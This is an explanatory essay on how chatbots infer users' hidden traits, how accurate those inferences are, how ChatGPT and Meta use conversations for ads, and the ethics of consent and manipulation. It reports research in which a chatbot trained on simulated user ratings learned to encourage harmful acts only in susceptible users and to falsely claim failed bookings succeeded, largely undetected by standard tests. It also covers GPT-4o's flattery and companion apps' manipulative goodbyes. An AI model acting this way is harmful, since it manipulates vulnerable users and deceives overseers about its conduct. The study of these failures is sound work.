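A language model can draw conclusions from a new user's first message, without a table of other users, because it has already learned from its training text how people in different situations tend to write. In the invented film example, the recommender could predict that Eli would like the gay romance only because other men had rated the same films. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn".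 GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

### What a user said and what follows from it

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from inference. Memory is what a system keeps of a user's earlier messages, word for word or in paraphrase. An inference is a conclusion about the user that they did not state. A chatbot's user model, meaning whatever it stores or computes about a particular user and uses to adapt its behaviour, can include both.

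Suppose Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a message asking her manager for sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still hand over some work for a client tonight. The chatbot's memory might record that she had a fever and asked for time off. The chatbot could also infer that she has a client-facing job, may have a recurring illness, and does not feel free to stop working when she is ill, perhaps because of her manager.

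All of these inferences could be wrong even if the memory is accurate. Alice may have caught two colds in a row, and she may have offered to finish the work because she likes the client. Deleting an inference may not get rid of it, since a system that can still read the email can draw it again.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list lasting facts about users from their conversations, then asked annotators whether the conversations supported each one. The annotators doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the supposed facts when the conversations were real, compared with the artificial conversations that researchers often use to test personalisation.

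Another language model then sorted the doubtful facts by type of error. Just over half were lasting traits inferred from thin evidence, such as that a user "is learning French" from a single translation request. Another 16% came from confusing the task with the person, such as the conclusion that a user had five years of marketing experience, drawn from a fictional cover letter. The annotators did not know the users, so they could judge whether the text supported a claim but not whether the claim was true.

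### How accurate the inferences are

In the best-known early measurement, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, read the comments, and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including sex, age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, ranging from about 98% for sex to 62.5% for income. After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

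These figures measure agreement with careful human readers. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the readers were right, and Staab and colleagues left out answers the readers were unsure about. The test therefore covered only facts that a person could find in the text or its context, so it does not show that GPT-4 can detect traits that human readers would miss.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used invented users so that they could check inferences against known answers. A language model simulated 240 people chatting about their mental health, each with a profile based on an American health survey, and was instructed to treat personal information as private. A separate model could recover 33–41% of a profile's 21 attributes, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of those it inferred. However,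 a language model may express its assigned profile in a more stereotyped way than a real person would, which would make the profile easier to guess.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) reports a study in which 566 Americans each exchanged 15 turns with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The participants knew they were talking to an AI system but not what the study was for. GPT-4 then read each conversation and scored the person on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers compared these scores with a 60-item questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards.

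| Instruction to the chatbot | Average correlation with the questionnaire | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Get to know the user and secretly rate their personality | 0.44 | about 20% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | about 5% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | about 1% |

The best result is a little below the 0.49 that Youyou and colleagues reported for Facebook friends, though the two studies used different questionnaires. Participants enjoyed the secret assessment about as much as the ordinary getting-to-know-you chat, so they would have had little reason to suspect it. Users would also have little reason to suspect the dishonest recommender that Bhagat and colleagues imagined, because it could ask revealing questions and still give decent recommendations.

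The helpful assistant is closest to how most people use ChatGPT, and its conversations gave GPT-4 very little information for inferring traits. A person's full chat history might reveal more than 15 turns do, but Peters and colleagues did not test this.

Two later studies were less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models transcripts of interviews in which 555 adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The correlation between the models' estimates and people's own questionnaire answers was at most 0.27, and for many questions it was near zero or negative. Longer transcripts did not reliably help. In a separate test, excerpts of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gave better correlations than full transcripts.

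Yet when Zhu and colleagues tested one model repeatedly, it gave nearly the same scores each time. A user who asks a chatbot about her personality on three different days and gets the same answer may take this as a sign that it is right, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. However, the questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and such a rough measure would lower the correlation even for a very good judge of character.

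Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked GPT-4 and four smaller models whether each of the Big Five traits was present in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. No combination of model and instructions gave consistently reliable answers. Part of the failure may come from the simpler instructions, which told the models to judge "the content of the text, not the person", although the correct answers described the person. The paper also summarises an experiment by Derner and colleagues with 155 Czech participants, whose partners judged their personalities better than GPT-4 did from four short texts.

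The results look better again in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-three people had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the resulting scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait. With so few people, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.64.

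These conversations also resembled a questionnaire. One began by asking whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Someone who answers that question has more or less told the chatbot how extraverted they are. Language models seem to infer traits best when they can ask people about themselves, and much worse from conversations about other things. The results are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot can notice a trait before its user does. As with Facebook Likes, the researchers also measured accuracy against people's own descriptions of themselves.

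Newer models now outperform those used in all of these studies. They may draw better inferences, but they can't recover information that a conversation does not contain.

### How a model represents its user

A chatbot can adapt to a trait without writing down a guess about it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such guesses inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. As the model processes a conversation, it turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers, and it recalculates the list at each of its successive layers. The researchers proceeded as follows:

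1. They had language models write thousands of conversations between a chatbot and users with an assigned age, gender, level of education or social and economic status.
2. They added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation, and recorded the model's internal numbers at that point.
3. For each category, such as "older adult", they fitted a logistic regression that estimates from the 5,120 numbers whether the user belongs to it. Researchers call such a tool a probe.
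4. They tested the probes on conversations that they had left out of the fitting.

The analyst in the film example used this method on the user vectors, where each man had two numbers instead of 5,120. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time. Probes generally did better in the later layers, which suggests they were not just picking up individual words.

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Chen and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers while it was answering, shifting them toward one kind of user for one answer and toward the opposite kind for the other. They used 30 questions per attribute, chosen because the answer might reasonably depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was meant for which kind of user for 93–100% of the questions.

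One of the disturbing changes involved a question about travelling to Hawaii. The model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The researchers then built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that displays the probes' readings and lets users change them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. However, all 19 people had a college degree and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, so someone who assumed that every participant was a college-educated woman between 18 and 64 would have been right more than 80% of the time. The readings were also less accurate for women than for men (59% compared with 70%, averaged over all turns).

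The users' experiments with the controls are more informative. When a man who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary lowered his status on the dashboard, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people found the answers more detailed after they set their gender to male. A fourth, a woman who also got better answers that way, said she was sad that these settings "didn't actually match my profile".

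The chatbot also kept suggesting dresses to the man who had asked about the Maldives. The dashboard showed that it was treating him as a woman, so he could see why he was getting that advice, even though the chatbot had his gender wrong. These are a few people's experiences with a model from 2023, and they do not show how often current chatbots treat people differently in this way.

### Users who saw their own inferences

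TalkTuner's users saw four broad attributes, while Monteiro and colleagues showed people much more specific conclusions from their own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users uploaded their past conversations to a research tool. The tool extracted what they had said and used a language model to propose conclusions, each linked to the messages behind it. These conclusions show what a chatbot could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT computes.

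Each of the 18 participants rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants had picked half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool had picked the other half as especially sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5. They reported much more interest than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

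Some of the participants' discomfort came from being misrepresented. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the tool presented a detail from it as a fact about that person. Another had brainstormed about acting for a business course, and the tool listed acting as a personal interest. In all, participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable.

Another 15 inferences were accurate but made participants uncomfortable, including one about a participant's gender identity based on a question about legal records. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7 out of 5, for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising.

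People's comfort also depended on who would use the inferences. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 if the chatbot company used them to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used them, and 2.34 if outside tools used them to act on the person's behalf. Monteiro and colleagues recruited regular ChatGPT users, most of whom knew a lot about AI, so people who avoid chatbots over privacy concerns might well have been less comfortable.

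When told she might be socially isolated, one woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows." That reaction makes sense only if she already suspected it. She was surprised that the tool could infer this from conversations in which she had not said so.

### Memory and age prediction in use

ChatGPT's Saved Memory feature condenses past conversations into short items that it can use in later ones. Users can read and delete these items. But the list does not include guesses about a user's traits that a model makes while writing a reply, like those TalkTuner displayed, so someone could clear the list and still get answers that depend on such guesses.

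What an assistant remembers about its user can also reveal a trait to other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that answer messages on a user's behalf. Suppose an assistant has records suggesting that its user has diabetes, and a travel coordinator at work asks about a hotel booking. If the assistant requests a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the coordinator can guess the diagnosis, even though the reply never mentions it.

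The researchers created 950 such cases with invented users and routine tasks that the assistant could complete without hinting at the trait. Another language model read only the incoming message and the reply, then tried to guess the user's health condition, religion or financial trouble. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the guessing model's success rate on replies from assistants with no sensitive records in memory.

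When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guesser could still infer it in 16–25%. A trait counted as inferred if it was among the guesser's top three guesses for any of five replies, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. An assistant that obeys an instruction not to mention a condition can therefore still reveal it by trying to be considerate.

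OpenAI also uses an inferred trait to decide which version of ChatGPT someone gets. On 20 January, Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the company was introducing a system to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and would extend it to the European Union within weeks. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may consider the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. It can apply teen protections even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. Much of this evidence is more like the engagement signals a recommender uses than a close reading of messages.

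OpenAI acknowledges that its age-prediction system sometimes mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, adults wrongly treated as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that teenagers wrongly offered adult settings can say they are under 18 and verify their age, but their parents cannot do this for them. Adults who lose features have much more reason to complain than 16-year-olds who gain them, so complaints will give OpenAI a better picture of its mistakes about adults than of its mistakes about teenagers.

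People can correct these mistakes because they know how old they are and can usually prove it, for example by sending Persona a selfie. They have no similar way to prove that they are not neurotic.

### Asking ChatGPT for self-insight

Many people have asked ChatGPT to use their past conversations to tell them something they may not know about themselves. This is the clearest case of a system that attributes a trait to users before they recognise it, because ChatGPT states the trait in words, whereas a recommender only displays videos. As with the stories about feeds, people are more likely to share an answer that moved them than one that was obviously wrong.

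The Monteiro study comes closest to testing this request. One participant said the tool had revealed patterns that "maybe I wouldn't have been aware of", and compared it to a journal. Another said it helped with knowing "myself more". But the only check on accuracy was the participants' own opinion, which is a poor test of whether someone has learned something new. A user may agree with a claim because she already believed it, in which case the chatbot did not discover it. If the claim is new to her, she may accept it because it is right or because of the Barnum effect.

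People's ratings of how accurately a personality score describes them are weak evidence that the score is correct. In the personality study by Matšenas and colleagues, participants saw one set of scores from their conversations with the chatbot and another from the questionnaire. The two sets differed systematically on agreeableness and extraversion, yet participants rated both about equally accurate, at around 4 out of 5.

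Asking the chatbot to justify its answer does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models are unreliable at explaining how they arrived at their output, and often give convincing reasons that played no part in producing it. Links to the original messages, as in the Monteiro study, are more useful because users can judge whether what they wrote supports the claim.

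In a fairer test, researchers would give each person two answers, one based on their own chat history and one based on that of a stranger of similar age and occupation, with giveaways such as names and hobbies removed. If people chose the stranger's answer as often as their own, the apparent insight would be flattery or guesswork. If they could pick out their own, it would contain something specific to them, but they might recognise it only because they already knew it. To check whether it was both new and true, researchers would have to record what people believed about themselves before they asked ChatGPT, then compare its claims with evidence other than their own opinion, such as ratings from close friends or their behaviour over the following year.

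## Whether chatbots come to exploit what they infer

A chatbot exploits an inferred trait if it treats people who seem to have the trait differently, in a way that harms them and either benefits its operator or raises its score in training. It can do this without intending anything.

The main reason to worry more about chatbots than about feeds is that a chatbot can write new content, ask questions first, and adapt each reply to the user's last answer, while a recommender can only choose among existing items. Suppose a woman is lonely but thinks she is only bored. A feed can show her more of the videos she lingers on and include an advertisement for a dating app. A chatbot can ask how she spent the weekend and, when her answer mentions nobody else, recommend a paid companion app in words tailored to what she said.

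It is easy to overstate this contrast. TikTok has so many videos that choosing one can come close to writing one to order, and it plays the next video whether or not the user says anything. She can also question a chatbot's advice, which she can't do with a video. The argument depends on several separate claims, and the evidence for them varies:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot can draw out a trait by asking questions | A GPT-4 chatbot told to assess personality secretly did much better than one told only to be helpful | Shown, when someone instructs it to |
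| Its answers vary with what it has inferred | Researchers changed LLaMa2Chat-13B's travel advice by shifting its internal reading of the user's status | Shown in a model from 2023 |
| Answers fitted to a trait persuade better | Experiments disagree | Unsettled |
| Business or training rewards the chatbot for using the trait against the user | Simulations, and indirect evidence from products | Mostly assumed |

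A chatbot that understands its users but doesn't exploit what it infers could simply be more useful to them. However, an operator might deliberately use inferred traits to sell things, or training might produce the same behaviour without anyone wanting it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

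The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers on the Free and Go plans. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which OpenAI describes as topics, keywords or kinds of conversation where a product may be relevant. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system considers these hints, the ad's text, the page it links to, and the context and intent of the current conversation. If several ads qualify, it also considers the advertisers' bids. For users with personalisation switched on, it can also draw on past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not the chats or memories.

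Users can switch off ad personalisation, but the current conversation still affects which ads they see. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It also withholds ads from users whom its age-prediction system identifies as under 18, so in this case an inferred trait protects them from advertising.

OpenAI says that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". Sexual orientation is not on that list, though the word "including" means the rule may still cover it. The rule restricts only what an ad appears beside, so it might not prevent OpenAI from using something a user wrote about her health last month to help select an ad beside today's chat about luggage.

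OpenAI says advertising runs on separate systems and does not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, the ad system works much like a recommender, choosing among messages advertisers have already written. The worry that a chatbot will write its own sales pitch would then not apply to these ads.

A newer product, the business-sponsored agent, is a chatbot that answers questions about a company's products. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing these agents with selected American advertisers in September. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that eligible businesses outside the United States can now create them too, and that some advertisers can promote theirs as ads. OpenAI's help page says that an advertiser sees only the messages a user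 sends it directly. A sponsored agent should therefore start without a profile of the user, but it can learn about the user by asking questions.

Ads have also become harder to tell apart from answers. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label to an ad with no box and a label off to the side. OpenAI told AdExchanger that its ads remain distinct and that people should not have to guess.

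### Meta's use of conversations

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, short videos and ads they see on its platforms. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could avoid this only by not using Meta AI.

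Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers people's prompts, the responses they receive and the feedback they give. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that Meta also planned to use activity on other companies' apps and websites to personalise its feeds and its chatbot's replies, starting in the United States and several other countries in July. Users can turn off the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

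Meta says it does not use conversations about sexual orientation, religion, health, politics, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. In its announcement, it does not make the same promise about recommending posts and videos. A woman who asks Meta AI whether she might be bisexual could therefore see more bisexual creators on Instagram the following week. If she has forgotten the chat, she may think Instagram inferred that she might be bisexual without her having raised the question.

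A rule that excludes certain topics may also miss much of the evidence for a trait. Avoiding explicitly gay pages, for example, would have done little to prevent the Facebook Likes model from inferring that a user was gay. Similarly, a company could ignore every conversation about sexual orientation and still show gay and straight users different ads. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that chats are substantially more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data because they may reveal relationships, mental health concerns and political views.

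In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge described a possible shift from an "attention economy", in which companies sell access to people's time, to an "intention economy". Companies would buy and sell signals of what people plan to do, from seeing a film to voting, and use language models to steer those plans as they form. Part of the prediction has come true, as OpenAI now lists the intent of a conversation among the signals it uses to select ads. But showing a suitcase to someone who already wants one does not change what she wants, so the steering is still conjecture.

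### How training on approval can single people out

A chatbot could also learn to exploit people during post-training, when developers often train it on people's judgements of its replies. Many developers pay annotators for these judgements, but they can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. This training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like the ones people approved, including those they approved because they were flattered or misled.

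Training a chatbot on user ratings can reward it for treating users differently. Suppose users tell a chatbot that they want to start gambling again. Most rate good advice 7 out of 10 and encouragement to gamble 2, but a susceptible 2% rate good advice 4 and encouragement 9. The chatbot would get the highest average rating by encouraging only the susceptible users, if it could identify them.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
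|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 6.94 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 7.04 |

The model gets the highest score by giving good advice to 98% of users and harming the other 2%, but to do this it must tell the two groups apart. With these ratings, encouragement raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that had already received safety training, and repeated these steps:

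1. The chatbot answered users invented by another language model. In the therapy setting, for example, a user might describe an urge to smoke, steal or gamble.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot on those examples and began again with the new version.

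When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets and advised her on how to avoid being caught. In a booking setting where the tool always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. They gave the chatbot notes on each user, like those a memory feature might keep, and the notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on their therapist. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else.

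This experiment did not test whether the chatbot could infer the trait, because the notes all but identified the susceptible users. A follow-up came closer to testing this by starting both kinds of user with identical messages and no notes, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. A chatbot can therefore exploit an unlabelled trait if it has some clue that correlates with the trait.

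In the follow-up, however, half of the users were susceptible. If only 20 people in a population of 1,000 were susceptible, and the same clues flagged 75% of them and 20% of everyone else, the model would flag 15 susceptible people and 196 others. Only about 7% of those flagged would be susceptible, and with the invented ratings above, encouraging everyone flagged would lower the score. The experiments show that a model can target a very small group when it has clear notes, and that it can identify susceptible people from conversation when they are common. They do not show that it can identify a very small group from conversation, though a longer chat history might provide better clues.

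The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, which could make a harmful model look safer. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of making them, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

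Standard tests also did not reveal the targeting. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original model. A test that averages over typical questions is unlikely to detect behaviour that appears only with a few people.

The experiments simulated all users and ratings, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), also became much more harmful when every user rewarded bad replies. The researchers point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply.

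### Flattery and goodbyes

A related problem arose in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after release because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this might have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with users, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

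This supports the claim that training on approval can make a deployed chatbot worse, but not the claim that the chatbot singled out susceptible people, because it flattered users in general. OpenAI said a chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, use cruder tactics. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving.

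On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies the chatbot implied that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it pleaded or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies, so companion chatbots can evidently operate without them.

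The audit does not establish that the companies designed these replies. The companies have a motive, since they make money when users stay, and the models' training may reward longer conversations. But users probably created some of the characters, and a language model playing a devoted partner may be imitating clingy characters from stories in its training data.

In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six fixed replies and was free to leave. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and anger led people to send more messages after several of the other replies. Enjoyment explained none of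 the increases. These tactics worked without any knowledge of the user, since everyone in a group received the same reply.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

The largest study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The study used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.

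| What the classifier looked for | How often it found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in chats about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
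| The same, in chats about software development | Below 1% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures cover one company's product, and the company used its own models to classify the conversations. When the researchers checked the main classifier, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

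Conversations with more vulnerable users also had more disempowerment potential, and more often contained evidence that it had led to actual harm. This is one of the few measurements from 2026 that relate a user's apparent condition to what a deployed chatbot does, but it is only a correlation. A person in crisis may ask for riskier advice than a calm person, and the chatbot might give both the same answer if they asked the same question. The same classifier also rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm, so one rating may have affected the other.

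A fairer comparison would give the chatbot the same question after two different histories, one from a fragile user and one from a steady user. If the advice were worse after the fragile user's history, the chatbot would be responding to the trait. Chen and colleagues' experiment with the Hawaii question came close, but it concerned social status, and the researchers set the chatbot's reading of the user themselves.

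Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage mistakes that users notice, but it would also encourage mistakes they miss.

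Instead of training on raw ratings, developers can use a preference model, which is trained to predict which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 invented prompts, they generated 32 replies and used the model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to be disempowering as unselected ones, whereas raw ratings might have favoured disempowering replies.

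### How much depends on knowing the user

Most of these harms require very little knowledge of anyone's hidden traits. If a user asks a chatbot to confirm that she has ADHD, for example, it can flatter her by agreeing, without inferring anything about her. GPT-4o's flattery was not tailored to individual users, and the companion apps produced their pleas after four messages. In Anthropic's study, beliefs were most often at risk because Claude had agreed too readily with something the user had already said, and users usually sought that agreement.

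The simulated therapy users are the main exception. Gullible people probably do not think of themselves as gullible, so a system might respond to this trait before they recognise it. Gullibility is also more useful to a manipulator than sexual orientation or personality, because it affects how easily any message will work.

Developers have begun to test for some of these problems. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its pre-release checks, and Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions so that other companies could measure the same things. Such tests can catch a chatbot that flatters everyone, but to catch one that misleads only 2% of its users, a company would have to identify those users and examine their conversations separately.

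Many people also want a chatbot to understand them. The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study were much more comfortable with inferences that improved their chats than with inferences used by advertisers. If a chatbot infers from a man's messages that he is grieving, it could suggest that he wait a week before selling his house, while a sponsored agent could use the same inference to offer him a price that expires that night.

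## Consent, autonomy and what the law restricts

Companies that draw conclusions about their users usually ask for some kind of consent, through terms of service and sometimes a button that allows personalisation. But people cannot knowingly agree to reveal something they do not know about themselves.

Consent is still possible. A patient who agrees to a body scan does not know what it will show, but she knows that doctors are looking for disease and roughly what they might find. She consents to the search, not to the disclosure of a particular fact. People who let an app record how long they watch each video have rarely consented to a search for their sexual orientation, because nobody has told them that their viewing might reveal it.

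*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses a principle that would make this irrelevant: a person who gives up her right to privacy over some information also gives it up over anything inferred from it. That is plausible when the inference is obvious. If a man tells his colleagues he was at mass on Sunday, he can hardly object when they conclude that he is Catholic. The principle is much less plausible when the link emerges only from thousands of other people's data, like the one between curly fries and intelligence, because nobody could have considered it when they agreed.

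Even without valid consent, it is unclear what exactly is wrong with the inference. An invented case makes the possible answers easier to compare. Nadia is 19 and has always assumed she is straight, but she has recently become unsure and has told nobody. She watches a few videos by bisexual women to the end, and within a week such videos make up a third of her feed. The company stores no label for her orientation and wants only to keep her watching.

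### Hidden influence

One answer is that the feed manipulates her, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, such as a subliminal message. Others define it as pressure short of coercion, or as trickery. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) takes a view close to the trickery one. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to understand her own decision.

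In their view, manipulation harms a person's autonomy, her capacity to make her own decisions for reasons she recognises and endorses. Manipulation therefore harms her even when it makes her healthier or richer, though they accept that the benefit may sometimes justify it.

Nadia's feed meets only part of this definition. She can't easily find out why a particular video appeared, but she probably knows that the app chooses videos based on what she watches. The company intends to hold her attention, not to affect what she decides about her sexuality. Being unsure about her sexuality is not in itself a weakness in how she makes decisions.

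The feed would come closer to manipulating Nadia if late at night, when worry kept her watching, it showed her alarming quizzes about whether she was "really" straight. Susser and colleagues give a similar example, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements reach people who seem depressed at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. But a recommender could learn to show the quizzes this way without anyone at the company intending it, much as the simulated therapy chatbot learned to single out gullible users. A definition of manipulation that requires intention would exclude this case, even though Nadia would experience the same harm.

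Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation does not always reduce autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app designed to free people from social expectations. It prompts her to question her habits, and she drops several old friends and starts training for a triathlon. She has thought about these choices and endorses them, yet the app seems to have manipulated her.

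This is a weak counterexample to the definition by Susser and colleagues. Cordula chose the app because she knows what it is for, so its influence is not clearly hidden. Klenk and Hancock have a better argument. If a choice is autonomous only when the person endorses her reasons, we can ask where that endorsement came from, then where its source came from, and so on without end. Everyone's reasons can be traced to outside influence at some point. If Nadia thinks hard for a year and then calls herself bisexual, the conclusion can be her own even though a feed prompted her to think about it.

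### Control over what others conclude

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people some control over which data companies collect about them but very little over how companies evaluate them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them.

They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

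1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

This account explains why it would be wrong to sell a prediction of Nadia's orientation to an insurer, even if she never found out and nobody influenced her. The reliability test would also be hard to pass, because even a model as accurate as the one based on Facebook Likes would wrongly flag many straight men as gay.

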